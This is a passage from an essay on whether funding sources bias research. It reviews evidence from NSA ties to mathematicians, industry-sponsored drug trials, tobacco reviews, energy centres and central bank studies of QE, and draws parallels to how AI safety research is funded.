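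Jobs are the most likely explanation. Many American academics see their students hired by the NSA, so a professor who campaigns against the agency may be opposing the employer that makes a student the best offer. Mary Lynn Reed, later the NSA's head of mathematics research, finished her degree when the market for mathematicians was tight. She found a post at a pharmacy college and left for the agency a year later, according to University of Illinois College of LAS's *Mary Lynn Reed leads mathematicians at the National Security Agency* (2018). One commenter on Leinster's blog, signing as "Just Want a Paycheck", said many mathematicians worked for the NSA because they could not find university jobs, and thought Beilinson should lobby Congress for more civilian research money. Shulman agreed that some probably did, but said there were plenty of other reasons to choose the agency, such as a dislike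 of parts of academic culture.

The NSA cultivated these links deliberately. Its head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that early contact with students made them easier to hire, and that the agency was "locked in with key professors". OMB's *Mathematical Sciences Grants*, a federal listing, includes among the official aims of the NSA's grants programme producing more and better American mathematicians "for the benefit of NSA and the nation". Frontier labs have similar influence over AI safety, and a university researcher who takes no money from the labs may still hope they will hire his or her students.

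The disclosures may have made recruitment harder for a time. In November 2014 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, told an audience at Stanford that the agency's biggest challenge was "getting people in the door". When a student asked what it could offer researchers who had lost faith in the government, Rogers mentioned serving the nation and the chance to do "neat stuff that you can't legally do anywhere else". Neither he nor Bohannon gave figures for applications, so the main evidence that refusals had any effect is what Rogers said while trying to attract recruits.

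Patriotism explains why some individuals worked for the agency. A mathematician who asked Bohannon not to name him had felt "morally obligated" to help prevent another attack like that of 11 September, and had set aside his university research several times to do so. He was less sure after Snowden, because the ethics of the mission mattered a great deal to people with his motives. Patriotism is a less convincing explanation for the society's silence, because leaders who were proud of the partnership could have defended it in the Notices, whose editors were looking for such a defence.

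The simplest explanation is that most members did not care much. Hales said everyone knew colleagues who had worked for the NSA and that, with few exceptions, "no one really cared" before 2013. Vogan believed that ordinary members mostly shared their leaders' lack of interest, but this was his impression, and nobody seems to have put the matter to a vote, as opponents of defence money did in 1988. The value of the jobs probably mattered too, since members with no strong feelings about surveillance had little reason to risk a large employer's goodwill.

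### The pledge and the shrinking grants programme

In 2021, a new international group of mathematicians, the Just Mathematics Collective, revived the campaign by publishing a ten-page statement on the profession's ties with the NSA and inviting others to sign it (Leinster, 2021, *The Just Mathematics Collective*). Signers agreed not to collaborate with the agency or apply for its grants. The collective also asked mathematicians not to write letters of recommendation for NSA jobs.

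The request that professors refuse to write reference letters fits the evidence that jobs matter more than grants, but students would bear some of the consequences. A tenured professor who turns down an NSA grant gives up their own money, whereas a student who is refused a reference may lose a job, whether or not they share the professor's views. Thurston had made a similar point about professors who accepted military grants.

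In January 2023 about ten members of the collective and ten from the Muslim Justice League, a Boston civil rights group, protested at the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Boston, the largest annual gathering of mathematicians. They stood beside the NSA's table at the careers fair with a banner reading "Math minus militarism" and handed out leaflets. Seventy people signed the pledge, according to Middle East Eye's *Math minus militarism*. The organisers eventually made the protesters leave. Scott Turner, an AMS spokesman, said this was because they had stepped between visitors and the tables. He also said that one of the society's committees regularly examined the society's relationship with the NSA.

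The NSA had paid $7,500 to sponsor the meeting, which bought it a booth and its logo on conference materials. That is a small sum for the AMS to give up, and a very cheap way for the NSA to meet future employees. The seventy signatures are harder to interpret, because the pledge may have led some signers to turn down a job or a grant, while others may never have considered applying for one.

By then the NSA had suspended its mathematics research grants, a larger reduction than any of its critics had brought about. When Leinster (2016) discussed the suspension in *NSA Axes Math Grants*, the mathematician John Baez wondered whether the agency was tired of bad publicity. Leinster doubted that it would ever admit this, and noted that GCHQ was expanding its own mathematics grants. The NSA has blamed its budget, which is plausible because the programme had already suffered cuts before 2015.

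In 2024 the NSA was still turning away new research proposals "for continuing budgetary reasons". By 2025, its *Math Sciences Program* was offering up to $25,000 for a conference or workshop in algebra, discrete mathematics, number theory, probability or statistics. Everyone it supports, including students and speakers, must be an American citizen or permanent resident. The programme does not fund work on cryptography, to avoid appearing to endorse particular approaches. There is no public sign that the larger research grants had returned by late 2026.

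Civilian funding remains far larger, but it has become less secure. American Mathematical Society leaders fear that cuts at the National Science Foundation will hurt young mathematicians most, according to Scientific American's *Math Is Quietly in Crisis over NSF Funding Cuts*. The NSA now offers young mathematicians almost no research money, but the cuts may make it harder for them to turn down a job at the agency.

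## Does the source of funding change what researchers conclude?

The quarrels over defence and NSA money produced plenty of testimony but few measurements, because nobody had a large set of similar studies paid for by different funders. Medicine has such a set, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, governments and universities pay for others, and most published reports name the funder. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence on trials since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Other fields have fewer and weaker studies, but some concern situations closer to AI safety, such as employees who evaluate their own employer's policy.

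### Drug trials

The broadest evidence is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies had results favouring the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and conclusions favouring it 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

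A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favour a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies do. If sponsorship caused the whole gap, roughly one in five of the favourable sponsored studies would have come out differently under another funder. The ratio is an average over many kinds of treatment, so nobody can use it to correct a single trial. It also cannot hold in every case, because if 80 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, more than 100 of 100 sponsored studies would have to favour it.

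The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared how often studies reported harms, and the interval, 0.64 to 2.93, was too wide to show anything.

The review supports defenders of industry research, who often reply that company trials are well run. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on the standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards. They did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment. But the gap in results was still there, so a reader who checks a trial's methods against the usual checklist will not find the bias.

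A better objection is that companies may simply fund trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tests this by comparing trials that studied the same pair of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three with other funding.

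Oostrom repeated this comparison across double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial than in trials of the same drug against the same competitors without that sponsorship. The average effect was 0.35 standard deviations for unsponsored drugs and 0.17 higher for sponsored ones. Sponsored drugs were also 73% more likely to appear the most effective in their trial. The results were similar when Oostrom looked only at trials run after the drug had won approval, so early enthusiasm for new drugs does not explain them.

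The objection was partly right, since Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs. They also compare those drugs with weaker ones. Both practices inflate simple comparisons of sponsored and unsponsored trials, including many of those behind Cochrane's ratio. The 49% figure excludes their influence, so it is the best single estimate of the effect of sponsorship, though it covers only psychiatric drugs.

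Newer figures look more dramatic but are weaker evidence that funding changes conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding. All these trials had some company money, so there is no independent group to compare them with. They are also among the most cited trials of their years, and doctors are more likely to cite a trial that found a treatment worth using.

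Industry-funded studies do not always favour the product more than other studies do. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that 47% of industry-sponsored animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, had favourable results, compared with 72% of the others. The sample was small and the difference could be due to chance. But a plausible explanation is that a company that believes a false result in rabbits may go on to pay for expensive trials in people, so it needs accurate results at this stage, while an academic may need a striking result to get published. There is much less research on this kind of laboratory work than on clinical trials, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*.

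### Tobacco

Researchers who review a literature have more freedom than those who run a trial, because they decide which studies to include and how much to trust each one. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what hypotheses the study was testing. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were written by authors with ties to the tobacco industry.

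Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status. Only industry affiliation predicted the conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4. Odds ratios are easy to misread as risk ratios. If 10 of 100 unaffiliated reviews found no harm, an odds ratio of 88.4 would mean that about 91 of 100 affiliated ones did. The confidence interval was very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even its lower end would mean about 65 of 100.

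This study found the largest gap of any here, but it does not show that the money changed anyone's mind. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they were known to have taken industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities, and tobacco companies had a strong incentive to seek out scientists who already doubted the danger. Whether the money changed views or went to scientists who already held them made little difference to someone reading the reviews in 1995, because the literature was misleading either way, but it matters more to a scientist wondering whether a grant would corrupt them.

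### Energy centres

Policy reports don't have measured outcomes as drug trials do, so researchers have tried measuring their tone. Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, studied 26 university centres in the United States, Britain and Canada, some of which depended heavily on fossil fuel companies for funding. They ran 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned energy sources through VADER, a program that uses a list of words to score text as positive or negative. Sentences mentioning natural gas were more positive at the heavily fossil-funded centres than at the others, and about as positive as those from the American Gas Association, a trade body. At the other centres, solar and hydro power scored higher than gas.

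Two other Columbia professors, Bordoff and Heal (2025), criticized the study in *Comments on Almond et al*. They pointed out that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence but does not identify what the mood is about. For example, it gave a high positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They also found that about a third of the 1,556 "sentences" on gas from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy were fragments of tables, footnotes and page headers. When they asked ChatGPT about attitudes to gas in the same text, it rated 24% as positive, compared with VADER's 68%.

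Bordoff works at that centre, which received about 15% of its funding from fossil fuel companies in the 2025 financial year, so he has a conflict of interest too. But his examples are damaging and easy to check. He and Heal did not rescore the other centres, however. If VADER overrates every centre's enthusiasm for gas by the same amount, a better tool could still find the gap between them.

Their complaint about the comparison is harder to answer. The Columbia centre writes about pipelines, prices and Russian exports, while many of the centres in the comparison group study mainly climate change and sustainability, so they would write about gas differently whoever funded them. The study also found that centres with less fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about oil, the opposite of what donor influence would produce, even though most of the donor companies earn far more from oil than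 from gas. Almond and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no causal evidence, as Bordoff and Heal noted in a longer response.

A committee at Columbia University (2026) declined to take sides on the study's method. It thought the study illustrated a risk of bias, or at least of looking biased, but recommended against banning fossil fuel money. It also judged general-purpose gifts riskier than grants for particular projects, because nobody can trace a general gift to a particular paper and check that paper for conflicts. This is a warning against judging a gift only by its terms, since unrestricted gifts give a donor the fewest formal rights.

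### Central banks

Economists at central banks often study whether their own bank's policies work. After the 2008 financial crisis, many central banks bought huge quantities of bonds to stimulate the economy, a policy known as quantitative easing (QE). *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares studies by central bank staff with studies by academics. It covers 54 studies of how QE and similar policies affected output or prices in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

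Every central bank paper found that quantitative easing (QE) had a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. The average study estimated that QE had raised output by 1.57% when the effect was at its peak. A paper written entirely by central bankers put the figure about 0.7 percentage points higher than one written entirely by academics, after adjusting for the country and for the number of authors and their experience. The central bankers' abstracts also used more positive adjectives.

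Fabo and colleagues found that central bank economists who reported larger effects of quantitative easing (QE) on output went on to better jobs. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a rise of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. Germany's Bundesbank provides a rough check, because its leaders disliked QE. Papers with Bundesbank authors found QE less effective than academic papers did, though this result was statistically weak. In the team's survey of heads of research at 24 central banks, 38% said managers always reviewed papers before release, and another 21% said they often did.

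Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek, who had studied QE at the Bank of England, challenged part of this in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023). The usual statistical method gives outliers a lot of weight, and a few central bank papers had very large estimates. Weale and Wieladek repeated the analysis with two methods that are less sensitive to outliers. For a programme the size of 1% of national income, the gap in the peak effect on output fell from 0.16 percentage points to 0.06 with one method and 0.02 with the other, and neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. The findings about wording and careers held up.

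Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) replied that the largest estimates should not be played down, just as nobody studying earthquakes would play down the big ones. The papers with these estimates had appeared in good journals, and prominent central bankers had cited many of them in speeches. Newspapers had quoted one by Weale himself. The team's new analysis still found central bank papers more favourable than academic ones among low, middling and high estimates, though the differences were mostly not statistically significant. The two sides' results are fairly compatible. A typical central bank paper may be only slightly more favourable than an academic one, but the most favourable central bank papers are much more so and have had considerable influence.

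Fabo and colleagues also raised an innocent explanation that they could not rule out. People who believe in government intervention may choose to work at central banks, and sceptics may stay at universities. Managers who sincerely think QE works could also be promoting economists who agree with them because they think those economists are better at their jobs. But a researcher who noticed the pattern in promotions would still have a reason to hope for a large estimate.

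The academics are not a neutral standard either, because they need publications and journals prefer strong results. That should push their estimates up too, which makes it more surprising that the central bankers' estimates were even higher.

### How bias arises without fraud

None of these studies depended on finding faked data. The Cochrane researchers listed several points at which a sponsor can affect a study, from how the question is framed to "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products*, 2017).

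One of the earliest choices in a study is what to compare against. A new drug looks better against a placebo or a weak rival than against the best existing treatment, even if every number in the paper is correct. Oostrom found that companies choose weaker rivals, but she found no sign that they skewed the trial features she could observe in their own favour, such as the dose, the length or the kind of patient. Choices that don't appear in published reports could still have affected the results.

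Selective publication had a larger effect. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the maker of one pays for 20 trials comparing them. By chance, 10 favour its drug and 10 favour the other. If the company publishes all 10 favourable trials and 5 of the unfavourable ones, two-thirds of the published trials favour its drug, slightly more than the 64 in 100 in the example above. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, most of the sponsorship effect disappeared. The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

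Researchers word their conclusions after their results are fixed. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies had conclusions that agreed with their results 0.83 times as often as other studies did. At that ratio, if 90 of 100 other studies had conclusions that matched their results, about 75 of 100 sponsored studies would. The central bankers also described effects of the same size more favorably than academics did, though the evidence for this was weaker than for the overall difference in tone.

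A sponsor can also ask for changes. The tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned a review of sudden infant death syndrome, and the author weakened a conclusion that secondhand smoke was a risk in its own right after receiving the company's comments. Authors who take tobacco money often say that they keep final approval of what they publish. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* counters that the industry pays to get favourable messages published and circulated. Final approval protects authors who want to resist a sponsor's changes, but it is less useful once a seemingly helpful comment has persuaded them.

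That leaves self-serving judgement, the tendency to find the evidence for a convenient conclusion more convincing. Observational studies cannot isolate it, because funders choose whom to pay, but experiments can. In a 2013 study in Psychological Science, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, using standard scales of how dangerous a person is that are meant to limit personal judgement. The experimenters assigned each expert to a side, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to score the offenders as more dangerous, by up to 0.85 standard deviations.

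An earlier experiment suggests that the bias begins while people are reading the evidence. In a study published in the American Economic Review in 1995, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. They made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and offered each a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,500 when the students knew their roles before reading the documents, but by only about $7,000 when they learned their roles afterwards. Researchers are usually in the first situation, because they nearly always know who is paying before they look at the data.

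Neither experiment involved scientists or research grants, and courtrooms encourage people to take sides. Still, both experiments show that a brief and fairly trivial attachment can shift honest judgements, so a salary or a long series of grants probably can too, though we can't tell from these results by how much.

### The dispute over sugar

The best-known story of a funder buying a conclusion in nutrition science, and one of the most disputed, concerns a review of diet and heart disease published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1967. The review blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. In 2016, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described in JAMA Internal Medicine how a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid Harvard scientists to write it. The foundation had set the review's objective, supplied articles for it and seen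 drafts, and the published version did not mention the foundation's funding.

Two years later, David Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in Science that this was not evidence of a conspiracy. Journals did not yet expect authors to declare such funding, and many leading nutrition scientists of the time already suspected fat. The Harvard team was among them, so on this view the industry had paid them to write what they already believed.

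The documents are good evidence of what the foundation wanted, but neither they nor any other single case could show what the scientists would have written without its money. Even if Johns and Oppenheimer's account is right, the payment could still have done harm, because a trade group that pays only sympathetic experts can skew a debate without changing anyone's opinion.

Comparisons of many papers are better evidence about nutrition than this one episode. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that reviewers with soda industry funding were much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. A 2007 analysis cited in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found that fully industry-funded nutrition studies were about seven times as likely to reach favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions as studies without industry money.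 As in the passive smoking study, though, funders may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them.

Even sorting papers by funder can be difficult. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* covers 500 studies of meat and health. Of these, 78 had a declared tie to the meat industry, and it was unclear whether another 99 had one. If some of those 99 did have ties, counting them as independent would tend to understate any bias.

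### What carries over to AI safety

The figure of 1.27 doesn't apply to AI safety research. It comes from studies that mostly test whether a product works, whose results an outsider can sort as favourable or unfavourable. Much AI safety research doesn't test a product. A paper on how a model stores facts, for instance, may not be good or bad news for anyone. Tests for dangerous behaviour are closer to drug trials, but testers have no agreed measure of danger comparable to a standard depression scale, so it is often unclear what a neutral result would have been.

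The ways bias arises carry over to AI safety research much better, and some may be stronger there. Drug trials leave researchers relatively little freedom, yet sponsorship still made a difference. The difference was far larger in reviews of passive smoking, which required researchers to weigh many kinds of evidence and reach an overall verdict. A report on whether a new model is safe to release is more like those reviews than like a trial, because its authors make many judgements and usually know whose model it is.

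Central banks are probably the closest parallel to safety teams inside frontier labs. In both, employees evaluate decisions their superiors have already made, and managers can review papers before publication. Central banks have no product to sell, yet their economists described the banks' policy more favourably than outsiders did, so the parallel also extends to defence and intelligence agencies that assess their own AI systems.

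It is harder to tell which conclusions an AI funder would prefer than which a tobacco company would. A lab deciding whether to release a model may want bad news early and in private, as a drug company might when testing a statin on rabbits, and prefer a reassuring public report only later. A finding that a model is dangerously capable also advertises its abilities. A charity set up to reduce the risks of AI might welcome alarming results. Anyone looking for sponsorship bias in this field would have to decide in advance which findings each funder hoped for.

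They would also struggle to find an independent group for comparison. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the companies that regulation would affect conduct or fund much AI research, and academics often depend on companies for data and computing power even when they take no money from them.

Oostrom's method suggests a way around these problems. Evaluators with different funders could run the same tests on the same model, with the same access, and publish every result. This would show whether funding affects how hard evaluators probe a model and how they describe what they find, though it would not reveal bias in the choice of tests. A second team could repeat many tests of an AI model for far less than the $35 million that the average late-stage drug trial costs, provided the lab gave the team access.

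## Does the source of funding change what gets studied?

Comparing funded and unfunded studies of the same question cannot reveal the questions that nobody would pay to study. The American tobacco industry took advantage of this for more than forty years. Two surgeons had linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and by the early 1950s the evidence was hard to ignore. In 1954 the heads of the biggest tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up a research body that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that Hill had persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science Case Studies* reports that the new body looked for other causes of cancer instead of exploring the link with smoking.

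Some of the research was excellent. *When Researchers Accept Funding from the Tobacco Industry* reports that the council boasted of having supported the immunology that won Baruj Benacerraf a Nobel Prize, and that two other laureates attended a symposium Philip Morris held for scientists in 1981. A check of Benacerraf's papers for sponsorship bias would have found no reason to suspect them. The harm came from how the companies used such work. Each new possible cause of cancer made it easier to tell smokers that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused the disease, and the famous grant holders made the companies look serious about finding out. The council closed only when the companies' 1998 legal settlement dissolved it and two other industry research bodies (*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*).

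*"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China* describes how British American Tobacco tried something similar there, funding and promoting a liver disease foundation to draw attention away from smoking. Companies have also helped to set the agendas of public agencies. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* covers a US government programme against tooth decay, planned around 1971, that focused on reducing the harm sugar does. Around the same time, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette. This was sensible because the companies knew the product and would have to make any safer version. But a committee that includes cigarette makers is unlikely to put much effort into getting people to smoke less.

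### How common is it?

In 2018 Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues published a review of 36 articles on industry's influence on research agendas, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018). Nineteen of the articles compared the topics that different sponsors paid for, and showed that industry tends to favour products and processes it can sell. Food companies, for example, usually fund research on single nutrients instead of whole diets, which lets them market manufactured foods containing those nutrients as healthy.

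Bero called it self-evident that companies would fund research on their own products. This pattern does not show that other topics were neglected, because governments or charities may have funded research on them. Seven other articles in the review give better evidence of deliberate steering. They drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and described companies planning research agendas that would support their policies and protect them from lawsuits.

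The last ten articles surveyed researchers about their own experience. Those with industry money tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers disagreed about whether industry should have a say in the agenda, and their views tended to vary with whether they accepted its money. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out that surveys of this kind may miss a lot, because researchers do not always notice what influences their choice of topic. It also notes that earlier studies disagree about whether ties with companies have skewed academic agendas at all.

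*Scientist's industry engagement and the research agenda* (Pellens and Blandinières, 2020) surveyed scientists in Germany. Those who worked more with industry were more likely to consider commercial prospects when choosing a topic, and less likely to choose one because it would contribute to a current scientific debate. Some may have sought out industry because they already preferred practical problems.

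Coca-Cola is a more worrying case. When Fabbri and colleagues examined research paid for by food companies, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail to analyse. About 40% of the projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These figures fit earlier news reports that Coca-Cola had tried to shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity. However, two companies cannot represent a whole industry, and exercise is worth studying.

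### How a funder can shift a field of honest researchers

As the dispute over sugar suggested, a funder can bias a field without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s some cardiologists thought that suppressing irregular beats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could make some patients worse, so his group tested whether the drugs reduced deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic and tested whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

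Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and published many papers. The companies arranged for him to chair a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate such drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". Morganroth's method, which didn't count deaths, gradually became the standard one, even for researchers with no company money. In 1989 a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs greatly increased them. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

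Holman and Bruner found that Morganroth's views were the same before and after he worked with industry. Several company-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies had chosen people whose honest methods already suited them. The normal rewards of science then gave those researchers more influence, since people who publish a lot go on to write textbooks and advise regulators.

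To check that this could happen without any unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated a community of 20 scientists who must decide whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. But the scientists measure recovery in slightly different ways, so some see the drug do better than it really does. In each round, every scientist tests whichever option currently looks better, shares the results and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Occasionally one scientist leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of an established colleague, most likely a productive one.

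A company then pays for extra trials by any scientist whose methods put the drug's success rate more than three percentage points above the true figure. The money doesn't change how anyone measures or reasons, but a small amount made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. This happened because the funded scientists produced more of the shared evidence and trained more of the newcomers. When everyone used the same methods, the company had nobody to favour and its money did no damage.

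Suppose ten honest research groups each publish ten papers a year, five using method A and five using method B. A company that likes the results of method A pays the five groups using it enough to double their output. Method A's share of the papers rises from 50% to 67%, though no group has changed its findings. If new researchers join groups in proportion to their output, two out of three will learn method A, and the imbalance may last long after the company stops paying.

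Independent money can make this worse. If a public agency paid for 50 more papers a year, the effect would depend on how it chose which research groups to fund.

| | Papers using method A | Papers using method B | Share using method A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company's money | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Company doubles the output of the method A groups | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Agency then funds the five most productive groups | 150 | 50 | 75% |
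| Agency instead divides its money equally | 125 | 75 | 62.5% |
| Agency instead funds only the method B groups | 100 | 100 | 50% |

An agency that rewards productivity funds the groups the company has already made productive. This happened in Holman and Bruner's simulation, where public money helped if the agency ignored company-funded work when judging applicants, but did harm if it counted that work. Many of the company-funded heart researchers had also received government grants.

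One weakness of the model is that the company knows from the start whose methods will suit it. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, built a version with 100 scientists in which the company has to learn this from their results. The company could still prevent the field from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied widely it could lead the field to agree on the wrong answer. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made the field much harder to mislead. They suggest that a funder could do this by holding a lottery among proposals that had passed a quality check. They also doubt that an agency could reliably discount company-funded work, because researchers often fail to disclose the funding.

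Neither model includes debate about methods, which is how real fields correct themselves and how the heart trial came about. The models therefore show that selection alone can mislead a field, but not how often it does. For AI safety researchers, the main lesson is that asking "would this grant change my conclusions?" is not enough. A researcher could truthfully answer no and still have been funded because the funder already liked their conclusions.

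### What military money did to physics and oceanography

Historians have argued for decades about whether defence money redirected American science. According to figures from the historian Paul Forman, cited by Kaiser (2020) in the MIT lecture *Cold War Classroom*, the military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Forman argued in 1987 that this funding had drawn physicists away from fundamental questions and towards devices and techniques the armed forces could use. His main example was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. He thought physicists had lost control of their discipline but still believed they chose their own problems.

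The historian Daniel Kevles saw the same period differently, arguing in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished under defence patronage and became more diverse. The money supported high-energy particle physics as well as subjects such as microelectronics that were directly related to national security. He did not deny that physics had become part of the national security system.

Later research weakens the simplest version of Forman's argument. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields that Forman's side had relied on most. These physicists built military devices and worked on fundamental problems at the same time. Defence money also opened new subjects. According to Physics Today's *Cold War science*, the historian Benjamin Wilson traced the field of nonlinear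 optics, which studies how intense light behaves in materials, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

Both sides can cite nonlinear optics as evidence, since it was new physics and it existed because of a weapon. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what physicists would have studied with 98% civilian money, and there were too few civilian-funded physicists to compare with the military-funded ones. Rogaway did not have this problem with cryptographers. Forman is probably right that the military changed which parts of physics grew fastest, since it paid for nearly all of them. Whether that counts as distortion depends on how much physics there would have been without military money.

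The evidence on oceanography is clearer because the US Navy had a specific need to understand how sound travels through deep water, so that it could hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes describes how the Navy paid for ships, instruments and Alvin, a small crewed submarine. In 1977 scientists diving in Alvin found hot springs on the Pacific floor, where animals live without sunlight. The Navy had not been looking for them, but the discovery changed biologists' ideas about where life can exist.

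Oreskes also shows what the field missed. The Navy classified many measurements of the sea floor, which hindered scientists trying to work out how the floor spreads and continents move. Oceanographers came to think of the sea mainly as a medium for sound and submarines, and much less as a habitat. In the 1990s, some of them proposed measuring ocean warming by sending low-frequency sound across the Pacific. Many people objected that the noise might harm whales, and the oceanographers knew too little about marine life to answer convincingly.

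If oceanographers had refused the Navy's money, the field would probably have been more balanced but much smaller. Marine biologists would have gained little, since the Navy would not have funded them instead. A better remedy would have been civilian funding for the subjects the Navy neglected (the last row of the table).

### How much does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

Forman and Oreskes described whole fields over decades, whereas *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), estimates how much money it takes to move an individual scientist to a new subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also sets aside money for particular subjects and invites applications. Myers based his estimate on these invitations.

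He first used a program to score how similar the text of each invitation was to the abstracts of scientists' earlier papers, which showed how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier work. He then looked at who applied, accounting for the money on offer and the number of likely competitors. If scientists would apply for a distant topic only when the grant was large, he could estimate how much extra money made up for the distance.

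Getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, a fairly small move, took about four times as much expected funding. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a funder could quadruple it by doubling both. In an example from Myers, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and a natural next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. To make a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV equally attractive, the NIH would have to offer roughly four times as much. An early draft put the cost of such a move at an extra $1 million a year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

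A grant topic's similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more than the size of the grant. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Targeted grants therefore mostly attract people who already work on similar topics. This makes Holman and Bruner's account more plausible, because choosing suitable researchers is much cheaper for funders than converting unsuitable ones.

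Moving scientists to a new topic is expensive partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and partly because scientists spend years learning a subject and usually like it. NIH staff also told Myers that they aimed these grants at gaps that scientists had left, so the topics may have been less appealing than most. Still, Myers found that the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost. The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group that summarised Myers's draft, reported that many researchers went back to their old interests when the grant ended.

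It probably costs less to get AI safety researchers to change topics than to get biologists to do so. Many of them work with code and computing power, which they can apply to a new question without building a new laboratory, and many are early in their careers. The field is also small enough that one funder could noticeably change the mix of topics by creating 100 posts, which would have a negligible effect in biomedical research. Suppose 500 people do technical safety research and 50 of them work on a particular topic. If a funder creates 100 more posts on that topic and fills them with newcomers, the topic's share of researchers rises from 10% to 25%. If it fills them with people from the field's other topics, the share rises to 30% and those topics together lose 22% of their people.

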